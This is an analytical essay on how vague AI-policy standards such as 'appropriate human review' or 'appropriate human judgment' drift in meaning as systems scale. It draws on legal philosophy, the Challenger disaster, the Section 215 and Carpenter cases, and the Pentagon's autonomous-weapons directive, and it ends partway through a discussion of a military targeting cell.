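# How vague standards in AI policy are silently reinterpreted as systems scale

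## What a vague standard is and when its meaning has changed

A vague standard is a legal or policy requirement whose key word has borderline cases and no stated measure. AI policy relies heavily on such standards. Military directives call for "appropriate" human judgment, data-protection law depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful", statutes require developers to take "reasonable" care, and AI companies promise "sufficient" safeguards. The people who work under these standards have to supply the measure themselves, and that measure can change over the years while the wording stays the same.

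A hypothetical insurance company uses an AI system to decide claims, and its policy requires "appropriate" human review of every decision. In the first year, the system makes 100 decisions a day and ten employees review them. Some years later, it makes 100,000 a day, and the same ten people have about three seconds to review each one, down from most of an hour. The wording of the policy hasn't changed. The meaning of "appropriate" may have changed, the company may be breaking its own policy, or the policy may never have required more than a glance. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of how vague words work and evidence of what people accepted as "appropriate" at each date.

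### Rules and standards

Legal scholars divide requirements into rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished them by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge or other official applies it to what somebody has done. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard (the contrast comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*). For the insurance company, "at least ten minutes of a trained reviewer's time per file" would be a rule.

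Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards, which differ in who works out what the law requires and when. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards usually cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the official who later judges the act. When people can find out at low cost how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, since a rule can be elaborate (a table of review times for forty types of claim) and a standard can be crude. It follows from his cost comparison that growth matters, because lawmakers bear the cost of writing a rule once, while the cost of interpreting a standard recurs with every decision.

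All this assumes that an official eventually gives the standard its content. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) described two ways this can happen. A legislature may tell an industry to charge a "fair rate" or run a "safe system" of work, then withhold penalties until an agency has specified what those words require. Or it may demand "due care" from everybody, leave people to judge for themselves what that requires, and let courts correct them afterwards. Under both arrangements, the interpreter (the person or body whose reading decides what happens in practice) is someone other than the party under the duty, and usually leaves a written record.

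An internal company policy may have no such outsider. At the insurance company, the person who interprets "appropriate review" is probably the manager of the review desk, who also has a backlog to clear. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, saw a good deal of merit in value words like "appropriate", since they may treat people as intelligent agents who can think about what a situation demands. But he held that such words work worst where there is good reason to expect people to apply them differently from the officials who enforce them. The manager's backlog is a fair example of such a reason.

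### Vagueness, ambiguity and the heap

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and vague when a single meaning has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. A speaker can clear up that ambiguity by saying which she meant, but her intention alone cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen". To use that cut-off, she has to adopt it as a special definition, and if she says so, nobody will ask her to defend it as ordinary English.

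The insurance policy has both problems. "Review" might mean a check before the claimant hears the decision or an audit some weeks later, and the policy's author can settle that in one sentence. But if she announces five years later that by "appropriate" she had always meant ten minutes per file, she is drawing a new line, whatever she believes about her earlier intentions. Investigation can resolve some doubts about borderline cases, for example by checking computer logs to see whether the reviewers opened the files. But Charles Sanders Peirce, whose 1902 definition of vagueness the entry takes as its starting point, had in mind cases that investigation can't resolve because the speaker's own habits of language never settled the matter. Whether ninety seconds of reading was appropriate may be such a case.

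The same entry includes a riddle about whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Past usage of the word doesn't settle this. A speaker could appear to solve the riddle by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but he would have changed the topic. His listeners might miss the change if they thought he was applying the meaning everyone already knew. A manager who tells new staff that a three-second look "is" a review can change a policy in the same way, perhaps without noticing it herself.

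Philosophers study borderline cases mainly through the sorites puzzle, whose name comes from the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. Continue, and a million grains do not make a heap either. Put the insurance policy in place of the wheat and the argument runs:

1. Ten people who review 100 decisions a day review them appropriately.
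2. If ten people can appropriately review *n* decisions a day, they can appropriately review *n* + 1.
3. Therefore ten people can appropriately review 100,000 decisions a day.

Reaching the conclusion requires applying the second line 99,900 times, and each application looks harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what such an argument requires: cases ordered along some dimension, only slight differences between neighbouring cases, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The argument depends on what philosophers call "tolerance", the apparent property that a vague word which fits one case also fits a case barely different from it.

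Most theorists think the argument is faulty but disagree about where. On the epistemic theory, the second line is false at some exact number, which nobody can discover. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of sharpening the word. Every sharpening puts a cut-off somewhere, so the second line is false on all of them, though the cut-off is not at the same number each time. Neither theory would help the manager choose a number, but it helps to notice that the argument works equally well backwards, from the premise that 100,000 a day is too many to the conclusion that 100 is too many. It therefore cannot justify the practice at either number.

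The puzzle does explain how an organisation can get from one end to the other without a decision. If the load grows by a few files a day, the change from one day to the next is never large enough to call for a meeting. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gave a similar everyday example, an unwelcome task where it never matters whether one does it today or tomorrow. Real workloads also jump when a company signs a large client or opens in a new country, and a jump at least gives people an occasion to ask whether the old arrangement still works.

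Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, would have objected to the comparison. He claimed that abstract legal words are not vague in the way "heap" is. Someone who must apply "reasonable care" has to build a theory of what care people owe each other, and that theory will determine where the line falls in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law and language replies that a theory of careless driving would be a bad one if a single molecule of rubber on a worn tyre separated the careful from the careless. That seems right, and no sensible theory of appropriate review will separate 4,211 files a day from 4,212. Dworkin's point still has some use, because people who ask what the review is for (catching wrongly refused claims, say) can often tell that it has stopped working, even if they could never identify the exact number of files at which it stopped.

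### Open texture

The heap puzzle is about amounts, but Hart was more interested in new kinds of case. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one. Hart called this liability to run into undecided cases the "open texture" of law. He thought better drafting could reduce it but never remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are also incomplete. The lawmakers who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but they never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in their toys. Whoever decides whether the toy is allowed has to make that choice, and in doing so makes the original aim more definite.

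In *Garner v Burr* (1951), the English courts had to decide whether a poultry shed was a vehicle. Lawrence Burr had fitted the shed with iron wheels and towed it down the road behind his tractor, and a statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the shed was a vehicle under the Act, which Parliament had passed partly to protect road surfaces. The encyclopedia entry sets out one reading of the case, on which the existing law permitted either result. After the appeal court ruled, anyone could look up the answer.

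The insurance company might face a case like the poultry shed when a second AI system begins to summarise each file and the reviewers start reading the summaries instead. The policy's author never considered this situation, and there are decent arguments on both sides about whether reading a summary counts as "review". A manager who allows it makes the same kind of choice as the appeal court did about the shed, but she publishes no judgment and may not know that she has made a choice.

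### Why drafters choose vague words

Hart explained why someone might choose a vague word like "appropriate" on purpose. A precise rule, he argued, settles future cases "in the dark". He thought rules work well where one easily identified act nearly always outweighs everything else about the situation. Killing is such an act, so the law can forbid it and list a few exceptions, without needing a standard such as "due respect for human life". The time spent reviewing a claim doesn't carry that kind of weight. A ten-minute minimum would waste time on a claim for a broken window, and a reviewer could satisfy it on a disputed cancer claim by staring at the screen.

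Disagreement is another reason for vague wording. A committee that can't agree whether a review should take two minutes or twenty can still sign a document that requires "appropriate" review, leaving the dispute to whoever runs the reviews. A text rarely records this motive, so it is hard to prove in any given case. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) asks why judges write vague opinions despite an established finding that other officials are less likely to carry them out than clear ones. It explains the choice by judges' relations with other policymakers, and compares the trade-offs to those of delegating a decision. AI policy teams are not judges, but they seem to make a similar trade when they give up some control over the outcome in return for something else.

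Drafters also have reason to fear that a number will become outdated. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, American export controls in the 1990s first defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The institute uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a legal definition that stands in for an underlying goal but gradually stops matching that goal as the technology changes.

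The example supports the drafters' fear, but because those six updates were public, anyone can trace how the official idea of a powerful computer changed. If the regulation had said only "powerful computers", nobody would have needed to amend it, and it would now be much harder to tell what it had required at the start of the decade.

### Four measures of scale

"Scale" can refer to several different quantities, and an AI system can grow in one of them while standing still in the others.

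Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Training compute is a total, whereas the export-control threshold was a speed, counted in operations per second. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people later use the model.

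Capability means what a system can do, and it has no single unit. Researchers estimate it from scores on sets of test problems, or from the length of the tasks a system can finish unaided. It often rises with training compute, but better training methods or tools can raise it too.

Use is the number of decisions, usually per day. Time per decision is the total time people spend on review divided by the number of decisions. This average can mislead, because ten reviewers might study fifty files closely and never open the rest.

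In the insurance case, only the last two quantities changed. Another company might replace its model with a far more capable one and stay at 100 decisions a day. Its reviewers would have as much time for each file as before, but they might no longer be able to follow the system's reasoning well enough to catch a mistake.

### Telling the four outcomes apart

When practice changes under a vague word that has stayed in place, there are four possible findings.

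| Finding | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reinterpretation | People now accept something as meeting the text that they did not accept before, and nobody announced a decision | The same wording at both dates; early records that exclude the later practice; later audits or approvals that pass it; no public notice |
| Open amendment | The responsible body published a new text or a new official interpretation | A dated document, no later than the change in practice |
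| Practice always allowed | Practice moved within a range that the text covered from the start | Drafting records, definitions, early guidance or early approvals that cover the later practice |
| Breach | Practice fell outside the text, and nobody with authority over its meaning accepted it | A plain case of failure; a ruling or audit against the practice; signs of concealment |

Open amendment is the easiest to establish because it leaves a document, but the document's date matters. If the insurance company's staff start doing three-second reviews and the company publishes guidance permitting them two years later, the change is silent for those two years and open from then on.

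Telling silent reinterpretation from a practice that was always allowed requires evidence from the early period. If the first-year training manual told reviewers to read the claimant's letter and the medical report, that would be strong evidence that "appropriate" did not always cover a glance. If the manual instead let them sample small claims and skip the rest, a later move to sampling would not change the meaning, however many claims there were. A company's later assurance that the word was always this broad is weak evidence, because the company would probably say so either way.

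Hart argued that even the vaguest standard has plain cases at its extremes, so a breach can sometimes be proved even when the standard sets no measure. A rate that holds the public to ransom for a vital service is not a "fair rate", and no agency is needed to decide that. Approving files in bulk without opening them is not "appropriate review" under any reading. Spending three seconds on each file comes very close to that, but a reviewer who uses the time to check one decisive field might be able to argue that the review was appropriate.

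A company can't change what its duty means just because everyone there has come to accept bulk approval, since a party under a duty has no authority over its meaning. If bulk approval plainly fails the duty, it remains a breach unless a regulator, a court or whoever else has the final word knows about the practice and treats it as compliance. Courts, by contrast, do have authority over the meaning of a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law and language allows that a line of rulings can change a law beyond recognition while every lawyer involved describes the work as interpretation. The law has then really changed, and the change is silent if no court ever acknowledges it.

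On one version of the epistemic theory of vagueness, the meaning of a vague word depends on how people use it, so its boundaries may be unstable if usage varies over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites notes. If enough companies describe a glance as appropriate review for long enough, "appropriate review" may come to include a glance. The four findings do not depend on whether this is right, because they concern what people accepted and when, which is a matter of record. A deliberate decision can also be silent, as when a company lowers the bar in an internal memo and does not tell the people the policy protects.

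The test needs records, and organisations often keep poor ones. They often have the policy's text from both dates and good evidence of the later practice, but almost nothing on what reviewers did in the first year. It can then be impossible to tell whether the standard was silently reinterpreted or had always allowed the practice.

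## Why growth can weaken a vague duty

Growth does not have to weaken a vague duty. As its workload rises, the insurance company could hire more reviewers, or a regulator could decide that a system affecting more people calls for more care. To conclude that the bar tends to drop instead, one needs five premises:

1. The text sets no minimum.
2. The work of complying grows with volume, and grows faster than the staff who do it.
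3. The interpreter often bears the cost of a strict reading.
4. People judge each small step against the step before it.
5. Nothing forces anyone to decide afresh what the word requires.

If all five hold, accepted practice will get weaker as volume rises, although nobody chose that result. None of them is safe from objection.

### The unwritten minimum

The first premise is not quite true, because plain cases such as bulk approval give the text some minimum, though a very low one. At 100 decisions a day, the ten reviewers had 48 minutes for each file, and nobody needed to write down how long a review should take. The staffing ratio, which was not in the policy, protected claimants. As volume grows, that protection disappears and only the plain cases are left.

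The premise also doesn't establish whether growth would weaken or strengthen the duty. A text that sets no minimum sets no maximum either, and someone could read "appropriate" as requiring more of a company that decides 100,000 claims a day than of one that decides 100. The other premises have to explain why the duty would weaken.

### Dividing up the reviewers' day

Ten reviewers who work eight-hour days without a break have a combined 288,000 seconds a day. At 1,000 decisions a day, they can spend 288 seconds on each decision, a little under five minutes. The table shows how that time shrinks as volume grows, and what it would take to keep it at 288 seconds.

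| Decisions a day | Seconds for each, with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to keep 288 seconds | Share of files software must clear so that ten reviewers keep 288 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 288 | 10 | none |
| 10,000 | 28.8 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 1,000 | 99% |

A real company would hire more reviewers, but the second premise only requires their number to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. A company that bought an AI system partly to save labour is unlikely to multiply its reviewers by a hundred. Even thirty reviewers would have less than nine seconds for each of 100,000 decisions. The same calculation applies to armed forces that approve targets and insurers that review real claims.

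The objection that software can help check decisions is stronger than the one about hiring more reviewers. Suppose that 0.5% of decisions are wrong, and that a reviewer with 288 seconds per decision catches four out of five errors. At 1,000 decisions a day, five are wrong and one gets through. At 100,000 a day, 500 are wrong. Very good software might select 1,000 files for review that include 450 of the 500 errors. The reviewers then catch 360 and miss 90, and the other 50 never reach them, so 140 get through. The error rate after review rises from 1 to 1.4 per thousand decisions. If the software finds only half of the errors, 300 get through, which is three times the original rate. The result therefore depends heavily on how good the software is, and a checker that learned from the same data as the system it checks may miss the same errors.

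If we measure by error rates, the second premise almost fails when the software is good. But the policy still requires human review of every decision, and no person has opened 99,000 of the files. The company might be right to change its practice, but it would need to change the policy's wording too.

Reviewing only a sample has a similar effect. If the ten reviewers read 1,000 files chosen at random from 100,000, they still have 288 seconds for each. About five of those files will contain a wrong decision, and the reviewers will correct four of them, while about 495 other claimants with wrong decisions get no help. Sampling does measure the system well, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total. After twenty working days, the company would know how often its reviewers find errors to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and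 the estimate would be almost as accurate if the company decided a million claims a day.

So the second premise is true of a duty to review each case but mostly false of a duty to monitor a system. It is often unclear which duty a vague text imposes. "Appropriate human oversight" could refer to either, so an organisation can move from checking every case to checking a sample without changing the wording.

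### Who pays for a strict reading

At 100,000 decisions a day, the manager of the review desk has to ask for 990 more reviewers if she reads "appropriate" strictly. A loose reading leaves her budget unchanged, but claimants are worse off because reviewers only glance at their files.

A loose reading can also be expensive, since it can lead to lawsuits, investigations, or a scandal that may cost more than the reviewers would have. But a manager who reads the duty strictly has to pay for reviewers now, while the cost of a loose reading comes later, if at all, and probably out of someone else's budget. The premise therefore seems right for internal policies that only the company interprets. It is much weaker where a court or an agency has the final word, because neither has to pay for the reviewers.

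It may also put too much weight on self-interest. People who have good reason to fear a failure, and would be blamed for it, can still let a standard weaken.

### The last launch as the measure

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had known for years that the O-rings suffered damage in flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the decision to launch a mistake and traced it to a process she named the normalization of deviance. She rejected the usual explanation that NASA managers had knowingly broken the rules.

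When engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion of an O-ring, NASA officially acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The engineers then compared the next sign of danger with what they had accepted last time. In this way, NASA moved from a conservative standard in 1977 to a very risky one in 1986 without noticing how far it had moved. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, Vaughan wrote that the analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had persuaded engineers and managers that it was safe to fly, and that nobody was playing "Russian roulette". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and NASA treated the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle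 kept coming back. Some engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but did not have enough data to convince the managers.

The history fits the fourth premise closely because "acceptable risk" is itself a vague standard. As Vaughan told Times Higher Education, people inside an organisation can come to think something is normal when outsiders would see it as plainly deviant.

A run of good results is some evidence that a practice is safe, but little evidence of how much margin is left. Engineers are supposed to learn from experience, and NASA had reason to think some erosion was survivable when a shuttle survived it. Likewise, if 200 files a day bring no complaints, perhaps 200 is fine. But the insurance company's evidence is weaker than NASA's, because its reviewers produce it. A reviewer with 29 seconds per file finds fewer errors than one with 288, so the number of errors found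 per thousand files may fall as the checking gets worse, and the manager may mistake this for an improvement.

Vaughan's history is a single case, and she studied it because it ended in disaster. We can't learn from it how many organisations relaxed a standard step by step and turned out to be right. The cause wasn't a flood of decisions, so the case supports the fourth premise but not the second. It also fits the fifth poorly, because NASA did decide afresh before each launch, and the magazine Astronomy reports that NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure. Reviewers who use the previous review as their standard can approve each step of a gradual decline.

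### "Relevant" in Section 215

The best-documented legal example concerns American telephone records. *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes how the word "relevant" came to cover records of almost every call in the country. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, let the FBI apply for orders to obtain "any tangible things", including business records. As later amended, it required reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which issued the orders, met in secret and usually heard only the government's side.

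In March 2006 Senator Jon Kyl told the Senate that relevance was a simple and well-established standard, the same one that governs ordinary subpoenas. In May the secret court approved an order for "all call-detail records" held by the phone companies it named. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. The National Security Agency (NSA) stored them in a database to search when it had a suspicious number. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order that Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, had leaked.

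The government's reading had some legal support. Congress had modelled Section 215 on grand jury subpoenas, which judges reject as irrelevant only when there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. Courts had upheld some very broad subpoenas. In one case, Western Union's main agent in Kansas City had to hand over every money-order application above $1,000 for more than two years, and in another a doctor had to hand over seven years of patient files. The government conceded that most of the phone records had no direct bearing on terrorism, but argued that they were still relevant because its search method worked only on a complete collection.

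The Second Circuit called this idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Every earlier demand had been limited by a period of time or by the facts of a case, and the court had once cut back a subpoena for three filing cabinets of an accountant's papers. Records must also be relevant to something, and the government had named no particular investigation to which everybody's calls were relevant. Congress had excluded even threat assessments, the preliminary inquiries that agents may open without specific facts, from the investigations that could justify a demand. Collecting records before any inquiry existed was even further from an investigation.

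The court answered the argument from search methods with a point borrowed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. If a record is relevant because a search method requires it, the only limit is the government's technical capacity to take in and sift information. On that reading, every improvement in the NSA's computers would have made more records "relevant" under the same text.

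This met the four-findings test for silent reinterpretation from 2006 to 2013. Earlier case law on subpoenas excluded the practice, a court with authority over the statute accepted it, and nobody told the public. The government argued that Congress had agreed to the reading by re-enacting Section 215 unchanged in 2010 and 2011. The Second Circuit replied that Congress could not approve what many of its members did not know about. In 2010, members could read a classified paper on the practice in a secure room, without their staff. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with other members.

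The case does not fit the five premises neatly. One order covered everything, so bulk collection did not build up a few records at a time. The judges who approved it were not under pressure from a backlog or a budget. They also had to decide again every 90 days, and had renewed the programme 41 times by 2015. But nobody argued the other side in the secret hearings, and the Second Circuit suggested that this might partly explain why the two courts disagreed. The fifth premise is therefore better stated more narrowly, as the claim that nothing forces a fresh decision by someone who has heard from the people with a reason to object.

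Less than a month after the ruling, Congress passed the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, which kept the word "relevant" but banned any order that did not use a "specific selection term". Such a term had to identify a person, account, address, personal device or "any other specific identifier". A phone company's name, a city or an area code would not normally qualify. For continuing collection of call records, the term could identify only an individual, an account or a personal device. The aim was to "restore meaningful limits" to relevance, according to a House committee report quoted on the blog emptywheel. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the case, reports that the secret court still let the NSA restart bulk collection for a 180-day transition period.

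This amendment was made openly, and it moved the law part of the way from a standard to a rule. An official can check whether an application names a device without deciding what is relevant. Some vagueness remained, because the term must also narrow the request "to the greatest extent reasonably practicable", and what is practicable may change with technology. Congress seems to have expected arguments over the new wording. The Act required the secret court to appoint an outside adviser when a case raised a novel or significant interpretation, unless the court found this inappropriate. It also required the government to publish, with redactions, opinions that gave "specific selection term" a new meaning, as the Congressional Research Service's *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions* notes.

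### When scale tightens a standard

Three years later, growth in the government's technical powers led a court in the other direction. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans "unreasonable" searches, and since 1967 judges have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had to decide whether police needed a warrant to get records of where someone's phone had been. While investigating a series of shop robberies around Detroit, the FBI had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter, covering 127 days. It had no warrant, only court orders under a statute that required the records to be "relevant and material" to an investigation.

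The government relied on decisions from the 1970s holding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial or in their bank's records, because they have given that information to a company. Extending those decisions to phone locations would have been a small step in legal doctrine, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts saw "a world of difference" between those limited records and a full chronicle of a person's movements, and held that police generally need a warrant for the latter. He measured the new technology against the privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, so the baseline did not shift with each new case.

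Police once rarely followed a suspect for weeks because it was hard and expensive. That difficulty and expense protected people's privacy, much as a light workload had protected the insurance company's claimants. When phones made tracking easy and cheap, the Court replaced that protection with a warrant requirement. The dissenters in a later case complained that *Carpenter* had stretched the requirement to investigations it had never covered before, and they may well be right that its meaning changed. But the *Carpenter* majority published its reasons, so by the test used here this was open amendment by interpretation.

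*Carpenter* was deliberately narrow, and left open whether police could take a shorter stretch of location data without a warrant. Meanwhile, investigators turned to "geofence" warrants, which ask a company which phones were near a crime scene. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The government argued in that case that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, saying that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not begin only when an intrusion "goes too far". This avoids the heap puzzle, because if taking any amount of the data counts as a search, nobody can argue from two hours to three and onwards. The Court sent the case back to the court below to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

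Both *Carpenter* and *Clapper* depended on someone who could force an open hearing. Carpenter could object because prosecutors used his phone records at his trial. The ACLU could sue because the leaked order proved that the NSA had its records. The Supreme Court had turned away an earlier group of plaintiffs in 2013 because they could not show that anyone was watching them. A claimant whose file got three seconds of attention would probably have the same problem as that earlier group, because the letter refusing the claim would not mention how long anyone had spent on the file.

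## Appropriate human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without an operator's help. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a revised version in January 2023. Under both versions, the department must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version gives a measure of judgment, such as a number of people or a length of time.

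Military practice has changed a great deal while that phrase has been in effect. In 2026 American forces used AI software to help pick targets in Iran, and carried out about a thousand attacks on the first day. The directive allowed more from the start than many officials believed, and it probably doesn't cover the software that helped pick those targets, so the change in practice is weak evidence that "appropriate" has quietly come to mean less.

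### The text in 2012, 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classified weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempted supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they did not select people as targets.

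The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept this structure and the phrase about human judgment, but changed some of the wording around them.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons "shall" allow for it | Weapons "will" allow for it |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
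| Limits on an attack | A timeframe that fits what commanders and operators intend | A timeframe and a geographic area, plus other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on drones must not start selecting their own targets | No such sentence |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No test for when a change needs a new review | New review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" |
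| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | States no such exception |
| Systems that are not weapons | Not on the list of exclusions | On the list of exclusions |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that "shall" became "will" to follow the department's style guide, according to Human Rights Watch, which analysed the new text with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A drone that chose its own targets when it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would still need the senior review. A separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires legal reviews, regardless of the waiver clause.

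The move from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is harder to dismiss. Human Rights Watch calls the new phrase weaker and notes that it appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the old one. The new wording may be more candid, since no test could ensure that a weapon will work in battle, but it comes with no stated measure of how much confidence is sufficient.

Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. The department published both texts, so every change in the table was an open amendment.

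On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was worried about a rapid update, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text curtailed human judgment. The deadline was September 3, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. The department may have finished a revision without publishing it. If military units already followed that revision, the public would not know about the change until the department published it.

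### Judgment, the loop and control

People often summarise the directive as requiring "a human in the loop", usually meaning that a person must approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called this a myth. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and he wrote that the omission was intentional. On his account, "appropriate" judgment means that an accountable person makes an informed decision before anyone uses force, which may be some time before the weapon picks its target.

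Horowitz illustrates this with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it, but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track. The gun then engages them faster than anyone could by hand. Horowitz sees human judgment in the commander's decision to protect the ship with the Phalanx and in the operator's decision to change modes.

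Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile fired where the enemy has cut off communications. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses a computer-vision algorithm to find an enemy aircraft, and nobody can call it back. He compares this to firing one of today's radar-guided missiles, except that the new one has a smarter seeker.

The directive's definitions support him. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can act without further human action and explains how officials may approve them, so it can't also require a person to approve every shot. Even so, a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". NOTUS published the statement in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, alongside an interview with Horowitz. The two accounts agree if the official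 meant that somebody always approves the mission. If the official meant that somebody approves each shot, the policy described is stricter than the directive.

Horowitz's reading leaves open how far in advance a person may exercise judgment. A Phalanx operator switches modes with the attack already under way. But Horowitz also imagines a commander sending out an uncrewed aircraft to hunt enemy bombers, and that aircraft might choose its targets long after the commander's decision. The 2023 text restricts this somewhat by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match what commanders and operators intend, or else break off or seek new instructions. But a commander can intend a long mission over a wide area. As such aircraft gain range and endurance, one decision could cover more and more attacks, and the directive sets no point at which that decision stops being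 a judgment about any of them.

Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair, since the directive names the three officials who must verify that each weapon under senior review allows enough judgment. But outsiders can't learn from those officials' decisions how much judgment was enough for a given weapon. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and an official at the 2023 briefing declined to discuss individual weapons. By contrast, after *Garner v Burr*, anyone could look up whether a poultry shed on wheels was a vehicle.

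In UN talks, many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also uses. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries consider a new treaty on autonomous weapons necessary. The group wants the treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without such control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It prefers "control" because the word covers both a mental judgment and the physical act that carries it out. Horowitz explains that the United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The 2023 revision deleted several uses of "control", which the official at the briefing attributed to technical accuracy and to questions about how control differed from judgment.

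"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so a treaty that used it would also have borderline cases. But the choice between "judgment" and "control" affects real weapons, because an operator can finish exercising judgment before launch, while control suggests a power to intervene afterwards, which nobody has over Horowitz's missile. An "appropriate" amount of judgment can also be very small if the circumstances call for little, whereas "meaningful" seems to rule out a token amount in any circumstances. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

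### A targeting cell of twenty people

All of Horowitz's examples are weapons, but much of the recent growth in military AI has come earlier in the process, when people decide what to attack. The main American system for this is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to sort drone footage with computer vision. It collects data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets, and sends proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval.

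In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco (2024) studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the Iraq war cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

At equal output, the smaller cell has about a hundredth of the staff time for each target. That doesn't have to reduce the thought people give to whether a target is lawful, because much of the older work consisted of gathering data, matching munitions to targets and passing requests along by hand, and software can take over those tasks. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, with practice targets. To tell whether judgment had shrunk, we would need to compare the time people in each cell spent deciding whether targets were lawful,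 but Probasco's study was about how the army built the system.

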